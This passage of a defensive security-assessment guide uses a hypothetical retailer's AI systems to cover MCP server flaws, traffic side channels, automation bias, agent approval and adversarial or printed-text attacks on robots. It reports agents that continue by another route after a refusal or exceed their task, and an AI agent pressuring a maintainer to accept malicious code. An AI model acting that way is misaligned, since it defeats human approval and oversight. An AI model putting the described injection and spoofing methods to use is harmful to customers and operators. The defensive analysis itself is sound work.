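MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. CISA's entry in the record lists known exploitation as "none", but it dates from 9 July 2025, the day the record appeared, so it doesn't cover later exploitation. JFrog describes the flaw as the first full takeover of a client's computer "in a real-world scenario", but this refers to the software being in real use, and JFrog reports no victims.

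### How many servers let anyone in

An MCP server also has to verify the identity of whoever connects to it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that responded correctly, 3,233 let anyone use their tools without a login.

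Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, actively tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reported in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% lacked OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets users log in on a service's own page, so that the application receives a limited token instead of their password. Kraishan scanned published code and arrived at a third figure.

| Survey | What it examined | Finding | Main limit |
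|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers on the internet | 40.55% had no authentication | Many may be tests or demonstrations |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% had no OAuth | Some may use another kind of login |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | 9.57% flagged for unauthenticated exposure, about 6.8% after correction for false alarms | Includes servers that only run on the user's own computer |

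These numbers conflict less than they seem to. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 69.55% of servers had no OAuth, but 29% of all servers used a fixed key or token instead. Quoting Padilla's 91.8% as the share of servers without a login therefore overstates the problem.

In a random sample of the open servers, Zhou and colleagues found that most were test or demonstration systems with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave strangers access to more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The retailer can check in a few minutes whether its own servers are open by trying to list their tools from outside without a password.

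### What an observer learns from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its size or timing. With the usual methods, the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant. Chatbots often stream their answers, sending each token as the model produces it, so an observer sees a series of packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that earlier researchers used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

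In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could identify conversations on a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing alone. They tested 28 models, using 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each sent 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the recorded packet sizes and timing, then tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

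They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The paper's text reports that 17 models scored above 98%, but its results list only 13 at 98% or higher. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

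A high score may mean little when the topic is rare, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the observer would catch a fifth of the target conversations without flagging any unrelated ones.

A single false alarm in testing can sharply change the projected precision. For four models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations, a fifth of those collected, would produce exactly that drop. Suppose an observer monitors a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, and finds 20 of the 100. At one false alarm per 2,340 unrelated conversations, the observer would also flag about 427 unrelated ones, and precision would be 4.5%. A test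 of that size can't distinguish a classifier with this false alarm rate from one that never raises a false alarm. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account, also warns that these figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

Even 4.5% precision might be enough for a government willing to question 447 people to find 20. The observer could also watch the same person over several conversations, which McDonald and Bar Or expect would strengthen the attack.

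They measured three defences, and none stopped the attack completely:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The scores come from versions of GPT-4o mini, for which the defences were unusually ineffective. Sending tokens in groups of five or more worked much better for most of the other models on which McDonald and Bar Or tested it.

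OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed answers. Mistral has a similar measure, and xAI has also deployed protection. Microsoft says its fix reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk, but the company is assessing its own work, and its claim applies to current methods of attack. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that other providers declined to act or had not responded.

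Few attackers would go to this trouble to learn that a retailer's customer wants a refund. An online pharmacy with the same software would have more reason to worry, and could send each answer whole rather than in pieces. The retailer might be more concerned about attackers identifying its software from the traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a method that recognises which AI agent produced a traffic recording, with a score of 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. An intruder could use this method to learn which known flaws to try.

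### When one agent trusts another

The retailer's refund agent accepts requests only from the assistant and never reads strangers' emails, but the assistant does read them. If a fraudster's email gets the assistant to request a refund, checking the sender doesn't help, because the request really does come from the assistant. The fraudster in effect gains the assistant's access to every agent that relies on it.

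Passwords and tokens can spread trust in the same way. Some MCP servers present a caller's token to another service as their own authority. That service's records then attribute the server's actions to the original caller. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of the servers he scanned have this weakness. The weakness is more serious on a remote server, where someone else's computer holds the token.

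The retailer can apply David C's rule about privileges to messages between agents. The assistant's program, rather than the model, should label each request with its origin. If a request began with a stranger's email, the refund agent should give it only a stranger's privileges. The refund agent should also check for itself that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, because the second agent adds no protection if it relies on the assistant's report that this was already checked.

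There isn't much evidence on how often such attacks would work. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 records of attacks on AI-controlled robots and similar machines, and found that robot networking and trust between agents had been studied comparatively little. They add that the number of papers measures researchers' attention rather than danger, so the gap shouldn't reassure the retailer.

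### Radio links and satellite navigation

The delivery robot depends on two radio channels, one for orders from the retailer and one for signals from navigation satellites. *Jamming* drowns out a signal with noise, while *spoofing* transmits a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

Encryption and authentication can stop an outsider from reading or forging the retailer's commands to the robot, but not from jamming the signal. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance what the robot does when it loses the signal. A robot that pulls over and waits is safe, although anyone with a jammer can then halt deliveries in the area. A flying drone can't pull over, so it needs a plan for landing without instructions.

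Satellite navigation signals are relatively easy to fake because many civilian receivers can't check who sent them. A receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by timing their signals. Radio travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that seems to arrive one microsecond late makes its satellite appear 300 metres too far away. The real signals are very faint at ground level, and a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. A robot can detect jamming because it loses its position, but if a spoofer gives it a wrong position, it may keep driving without detecting the error.

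Digital signatures on the satellites' messages help protect against forged signals, but an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later, with valid signatures and the wrong timing. The robot therefore needs a second way to check its position, such as measuring its wheel rotation. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres while the wheels have covered one metre, the software should reject the jump. An attacker could shift the position a little at a time, and wheel measurements drift too, so the robot should also compare its position with a map or known landmarks.

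Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first point at which the attacker makes the system's information untrustworthy. A spoofed robot that drives into a road therefore has a navigation weakness, even though its motors moved it there. Under the same rule, replacing the warehouse camera's video on the network is a communications attack, while holding a misleading picture in front of the lens exploits the physical environment.

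### Authentication, signing and narrow permissions

Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection. MCP's first version didn't require it for remote servers. According to Zhou and colleagues, a March 2025 revision made OAuth the framework for logins over the web, and a June 2025 revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them. The July 2026 version requires applications to check which login service sent a reply. The Agentic AI Foundation says this prevents a class of attacks in which an application confuses one login service with another.

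Servers don't always implement OAuth correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new application register with a server without a person setting it up first. The team could test only these 119 out of 2,428 servers. The servers they excluded included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The result is a good reason to test an OAuth login before relying on it, but it doesn't prove that every such login is flawed.

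Signing establishes who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The writer uses a secret key to attach a code that others can check. If the courier signed its tool descriptions, the assistant's program could reject one that an intruder had altered without the key. Kraishan says that signing is largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. Signing doesn't stop a dishonest courier from signing a poisoned description, or somebody from copying a signed refund request and sending it again. To prevent such repeats, each request needs a unique number, and the refund agent has to refuse any number it has already seen.

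Narrow permissions limit the damage when the other two fail. The courier's tool needs only a parcel number, so the program that sends the request can strip out everything but digits. The customer's address could then not leave through that tool, whatever instructions the tool's description contained. The assessor should check permissions both individually and in combination. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends free text to an outside company may each be reasonable, but an attacker could get a model with access to both to send the records to the company.

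## Human-factor vulnerabilities

Narrow permissions help only if somebody at the retailer sets them correctly and nobody widens them later to get through a busy week. Many controls in the other components also depend on people, from the second labeller who checks a sample to the employee who reads suspicious emails. When one of these people makes a mistake, a finding such as "the person who approves refunds gets 300 requests a day and can't see the orders" is more useful than "careless staff" because it identifies specific problems, most of which the retailer could fix in a week.

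| Who | What they can affect | Conditions that lead to mistakes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | The answers the classifier learns | Accepting a suggested label takes one click, correcting it takes several | Make both equally quick |
| Developers | Code, libraries and the agent's tools | Deadlines, and coding agents that keep asking for approval | A second reviewer for code that handles money |
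| Administrators | Accounts, passwords and settings | One account opens everything, and old access never expires | Separate accounts with end dates |
| Operators, who approve the system's actions | Whether a refund goes out | Too many requests, too little information | Fewer requests, each with the order beside it |
| Users, both customers and staff | What they tell the assistant and what they believe | Fluent answers with no source to check | A link to the policy or order behind each answer |

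The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that supports the first row. In it, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, but the retailer can redesign a form much more easily than it can change attitudes. If it doesn't redesign the form, the classifier's uncorrected mistakes become training data for the next classifier.

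Microsoft similarly argues that users accept wrong answers mostly because the system's design makes errors hard to spot. For operators, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The recommendation may keep changing, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the system or follow it without understanding it. Since the same design fault can cause either reaction, training staff to trust the system less would address only the second.

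### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a refund the assistant should not have recommended. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a fraudulent email the classifier marked genuine. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and much of the recent experimental work is in medicine.

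*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training to interpret medical scans. Each resident read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. The team wrote two versions of each case, one with a suitable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. They randomly assigned residents to one of two sets, so that nobody saw the same case twice. The only check on the reference answers was agreement between the two radiologists who had edited the cases, though two experienced readers would presumably have disagreed with few of the answers.

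| Residents | Right decision with correct advice | Right decision with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| 10 in their first three years | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 in their last two years | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The junior residents did worst on the most important cases, those with cancer, where their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the AI underestimated the risk. They trusted the wrong estimates somewhat less than the correct ones, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5 compared with 4. The senior residents rated the wrong estimates 1 out of 5.

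Because the experiment had no cases without AI advice, the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If the junior residents would have scored 60% alone, correct advice raised their score by about 17 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. About half of the estimates were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a product, and the residents saw no scans. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead professionals, but the retailer can't use it to estimate how often its own staff would be misled.

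### Does experience protect people?

Experience gave much less protection in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

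Later results conflict on whether experienced clinicians are less influenced by AI advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine radiologists brain scans on which an AI product had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. The three beginners confidently dismissed 63.3% of these features when they read the scans without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The three most experienced readers dismissed 63.3% both times. But *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which AI advice, wrong in 5 of 24 cases, changed the accuracy of early-career and established doctors by about the same amount. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making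 in Medicine* found 11 studies of whether experts follow AI advice less often than novices. Four found that they do, and seven found no clear relationship.

One possible explanation is that years in a profession matter less than the ability to check a given piece of advice. Atman and colleagues' senior residents had all completed a breast imaging rotation, so they knew what the reports should lead to. At the retailer, an employee with ten years in customer service may still be unable to tell whether a card number belongs to an order unless the screen shows it.

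General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 22 physicians who received unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while the 22 whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The loss on those three cases was probably larger, since the average includes the unaltered cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

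### Too little trust is also a problem

People also reject good advice, so simply telling the retailer's staff to distrust the assistant might not be a good solution. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. They kept their own answer 85.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

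The size of an error matters as well as its frequency. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. If the retailer only counts wrong refunds, it might not notice if hurried staff approved larger ones.

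Fear of blame can also lead people to accept the machine's answer. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe. An employee who gets into trouble for overruling the assistant, but never for agreeing with it, is in a similar position. The retailer can change that by recording the reason for each decision and treating both kinds of mistake alike.

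Showing users how reliable the AI is seems to help. In the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of 72 physicians saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone, 50% with inaccurate AI advice and 55% when the system could withhold it. However, withholding advice led to more false negatives, where a clinician misses something that needs treatment.

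These experiments used planted errors, but nobody tried to defeat the warnings, as a fraudster would. If all three models behind a traffic light read his email, the same text might fool all three and turn the light green. A warning that depends on the order database would be harder for him to influence.

### Approving an agent's actions

Companies often rely on human approval to keep an agent under control. The agent proposes an action, the program pauses, and a person allows or refuses it. This safeguard works only if the person can tell a harmful action from a harmless one and has time to do so.

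*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a user might see a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often users stopped an agent in time.

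Knowing about the risks of coding agents doesn't reliably make developers more careful. In the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% were very or extremely concerned that agents would leak secrets, and 73% knew of at least one incident or worrying practice. Those who knew of one had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of seven types of action. These findings are self-reported, and a survey can't establish that awareness causes anything.

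*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes repeated approvals partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. But an approval rate, taken alone, doesn't reveal whether fatigue is a problem. Most requests may be harmless, in which case a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Imagine two employees who each review 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful:

| | First employee | Second employee |
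|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | 985 | 977 |
| Harmful requests approved, out of 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Overall approval rate | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 10% |

The general relationship is:

approval rate = (1 − h) × a + h × (1 − c)

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, a is the share of harmless requests the person approves, and c is the share of harmful ones the person catches. When 1% of requests are harmful and c falls from 90% to 10%, the approval rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which the retailer would probably not notice in its logs.

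To measure c, the share of harmful requests that an employee catches, a company has to know which requests are harmful. It could occasionally insert a fake one, such as a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order, and make sure that approving it has no effect. Even an employee who catches all 20 fakes in a test could still be missing about one harmful request in seven, at 95% confidence, and a real fraudster may write more convincing requests than the tester did.

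Refusing a permission request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. At the retailer, a refused refund should therefore block every kind of payment on that order, including vouchers, until an employee reopens it. An agent can also exceed its task without asking for new permission. If it can edit help articles and somebody asks it to correct a spelling mistake, it could rewrite the returns policy without triggering a prompt.

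### Fewer and better requests

Some coding agents can act freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would cross its boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code among the tools that can work this way. Another option is to set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission granted in advance may not fit a later situation. Many current systems leave users to choose between repeated prompts and an automated reviewer whose reasoning they can't see.

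Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. The retailer could let the assistant pay refunds of up to $20 to the original card and send all other refund requests to an employee. A daily limit per customer would prevent anyone from splitting a large fraud into small ones. The employee would then have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

An employee who relies on the assistant's own summary when approving a request adds as little protection as a refund agent that relies on it. The approval screen should therefore take the sender, order and card directly from the retailer's records.

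### Social engineering

*Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving an attacker access, information or help. For example, a caller tells the retailer's help desk that he is the new warehouse manager, has lost his phone and needs his login reset before a delivery arrives. The help desk is vulnerable if it can reset an account using only details that a stranger could find out. The risk is greater if the company judges staff by how quickly they finish calls. Calling back on the number in the staff directory would defeat many such attempts, provided that employees can insist on it even when the caller claims to be a director.

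An AI system gives callers who deceive staff more people to target. These include labelling contractors, who can change what a classifier learns, and anyone who edits an assistant's standing instructions, who can change how it treats every customer. Voice-cloning software has also made a familiar voice less reliable as proof of identity. An employee with a grudge does not need to deceive anyone because they already have access.

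People can stop an attack by resisting this kind of pressure. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and that he refused. This one case doesn't establish how often others would give in. The assessor should record which defenses depend on someone refusing and whether that person has the authority and time to do so.

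### Unapproved tools and wrong settings

Security staff call the use of AI tools without the employer's approval *shadow AI*. For example, an employee who can't read a complaint in Polish may paste it, with the customer's name and address, into a free chatbot. The retailer then has no agreement with the chatbot's owner about how long the owner keeps the text or whether it uses the text for training. Connecting an unapproved agent to the company mailbox is riskier, because the agent will read strangers' emails without the restrictions that the retailer placed on its own assistant.

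Staff usually turn to unapproved tools because the approved one can't do the job or because getting a new one approved takes weeks. A ban alone may move the work to employees' own phones, where the retailer can't see it. The retailer would do better to provide a translation tool, respond quickly to requests for others, and let staff report, without punishment, what they already use. An intruder could use traffic patterns to identify which agent the retailer runs, but the retailer could also use them to find agents that its staff run on the company network.

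In a *misconfiguration*, the software works as designed but somebody has chosen an unsafe setting. For example, an administrator gives the assistant's account access to one folder, gets an unexplained error late on a Friday, and grants access to the whole drive to clear the error, intending to reverse the change on Monday. The assessor should list the unsafe setting under software and the conditions that led to it under people. An automatic nightly check could catch the setting by comparing it with an approved list. Clearer error messages and permissions that expire automatically would make the next administrator less likely to repeat the mistake.

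## Vulnerabilities in the physical environment

The assessor has to inspect the physical environment in person, because an automatic check of the retailer's settings would not notice a sticker on the lens of a warehouse camera or a server room with only one air conditioner. The inspection covers the scene that the cameras and other sensors pick up, as well as the machines the system runs on and the premises that house them. For a delivery robot, the scene is a public street, which anybody can reach without access to the system.

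### From a digital image to a real object

An attacker who edits a digital photograph can change each pixel value by an exact amount, but fooling a robot's camera means changing a real object, which is less precise. Printers can't reproduce every colour, shade changes the brightness, the camera adjusts its own exposure, and movement blurs the picture. A pattern also looks squashed from the side and loses detail with distance. A square sign 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is about 20 pixels wide at 50 metres, so it covers roughly 400 pixels instead of 10,000, and any fine pattern disappears.

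An attacker can collect or simulate pictures of an object at various distances, angles and light levels, then search for a single pattern that fools the model in most of them. The pattern usually has to be bolder than a change made to a digital image, so people may notice it.

In the best-known example, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The targeted classifier then gave the wrong label they had chosen in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. A classifier only names a sign, but a car must first find the sign in a street scene, which requires a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) responded that these signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time.

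*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs and a car in ordinary driving conditions. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object. The height of the retailer's warehouse cameras therefore affects their security, because an attacker has to reach a camera to put a sticker on it.

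### Published attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent models. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they listed five models, including the four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

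The team rebuilt three published attacks that stop a car from detecting a sign, because nobody had released the original code. They used two public models to calculate each attack's patterns, then printed the patterns and stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather, three times for each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model.

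Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time. With stickers, two combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested the attacks on other researchers' models. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign.

Three runs are weak evidence of "100% success" for those two combinations, because an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time. The 84 failures are much better evidence that the attacks don't carry over from one car to another. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands when they had tested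 one model from each of four.

### Why the cars' memory matters

The cars' memory of signs may partly explain the low success rate. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it could detect the sign and store it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, he has to fool it only once. Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack works at each one with probability x, independently of the others:

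chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of inventing a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five moments, the results are far apart:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Inventing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | almost 100% |

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to re-examine the three attacks on the models they were designed for. The stop sign attack from 2017 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was only 6.6%. For the most successful of the three attacks, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. These estimates may be too low, because the moments aren't independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres in a certain light will probably work at 18 metres too.

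Memory can't fully explain the road test results either. The stickers fooled only one car, which had a memory, and didn't fool the one car without a memory in any of six combinations. The recognition models inside the cars probably differed from the public ones in ways that nobody outside the companies can check.

Still, the study is good evidence that a weakness in a model need not be a weakness in the system that contains it. A car whose model misses a stop sign in half of all frames may still stop, because it may need to detect the sign reliably for only one second. The surrounding system can also make a model's weakness easier to exploit. If the retailer pays for a damaged parcel whenever the classifier detects damage in any one of five photographs, a dishonest customer gets five chances to fool it. If the retailer's robot keeps obstacles in memory for a minute, it becomes harder to hide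 a pedestrian from it but easier to halt it with a picture of one. The assessor should therefore test the complete robot, and should try both to hide things from it and to make it detect things that aren't there.

### Signs that a robot reads as instructions

Some newer robots and vehicles use a model that handles both images and text. Because the model can read, an attacker may need only a printed sentence to redirect it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wordings, colours and positions that would work across many pictures of the same kind of scene. They tested three research systems. For a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, they used a sign to label a dangerous roof as safe. For a drone searching for a police car, they put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. For a driving system, they used signs with instructions to proceed or turn when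 the car should have stopped.

The table gives the share of pictures in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted. The program that designed the signs had no access to these pictures.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
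| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often gave the attacker's answer with no sign in view, so the driving sign added only about 18 percentage points. (The introduction to the paper gives a success rate of 95.5% for finding a vehicle, but the highest figure in its results is 92.5%.)

Burbano and colleagues then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle and parked a second vehicle in its way. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4.3% of the pictures without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the parked vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, followed by the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think it was safe.

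The choice of words mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen word in the best colours worked 6.3% of the time, and a well-chosen phrase in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%.

These figures come from experiments on two models in research systems, not products, with no defences in place. The attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model and could query it in advance. A newer model might resist these attacks better, but better vision alone would not be the reason. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked more reliably in new scenes with GPT-4o because it reads text more accurately.

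Better vision might not protect a robot from printed commands, and the survey of AI-controlled robots by Liu and colleagues helps to explain why. It divides such systems into twelve attack surfaces, from the training data to the control of the motors. Printed commands belong to the "physical semantic environment", where the camera works correctly but the system gives the words too much authority. Stickers that disguise a stop sign belong to "multimodal perception and sensors", because they corrupt the observation itself. Half of the 58 attacks in the survey involve this second surface. Teaching the robot to recognise disguised signs would not protect it from a clearly printed command, which requires a rule about how text in the scene may affect the robot's behaviour.

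The retailer could add a rule that signs can make its robot more cautious but never less. A "road closed" sign could then stop the robot, but a "proceed" sign could not override a separate distance sensor that detects something ahead. A prankster with a homemade stop sign could still delay deliveries, so the robot should call an employee after it has waited a few minutes. The assessor would record the street as a place that anyone can reach, and would record the lack of such a rule under data, with the other prompt injections.

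### Fog, dirt and unfamiliar places

A robot can misread a scene without being attacked. Fog lowers the contrast, mud covers half a sign, and a robot trained in one town may meet a kind of kerb it has never seen. Liu and colleagues call it a safety failure when a robot misses an obstacle for natural reasons, and a security-induced one when an adversarial pattern causes the miss, though the collision may be identical. An assessor who looks only for attackers can overlook natural failures, which are more frequent. InternVL2.5, for example, sometimes chose to drive into the parked vehicle without any interference.

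Accidental and deliberate failures can come from the same weakness, so a test for one gives some evidence about the other. The evidence is stronger when the test finds a fault. If a splash of mud on a label makes the robot misread it, an attacker could cause the same error on purpose. The evidence is still limited, because an attacker can't easily make fog, and black and white stickers will hardly ever fall by chance into the pattern that fools a detector.

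If a robot copes with a thousand kinds of bad weather, the retailer still can't conclude that it will withstand a deliberate attack, because those conditions weren't chosen to defeat it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the cars recognised every unaltered sign, but one missed a stop sign with stickers on it. Deliberate changes also affected the parcel classifier far more than random changes of the same size.

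Conversely, a model trained to resist tiny deliberate changes may still fail in fog, which greatly changes the whole image. The tests on the commercial cars were done in bright sunshine, so they don't show how the cars would perform in rain, with or without stickers.

The two problems also differ in how often they occur. The retailer can estimate the number of foggy mornings from weather records and keep the robot indoors on those days. An attacker can wait until the fog lifts, and once he has found something that works, he can return to the same corner every day.

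Some fixes help with both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. A robot that slows down when its camera and distance sensor disagree will handle a dirty lens better and be harder to fool with a picture. Software that warns when a scene looks unlike its training images should help in fog and in an unfamiliar town, but it may not flag a clean, well-lit sign with a false instruction on it.

### Faults in a graphics processor's memory

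The machines that run the model have physical weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit at least one of them without entering the building. Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, whose memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. The memory cells sit in rows so tightly packed that very frequent access to one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attack that does this deliberately is called *Rowhammer*.

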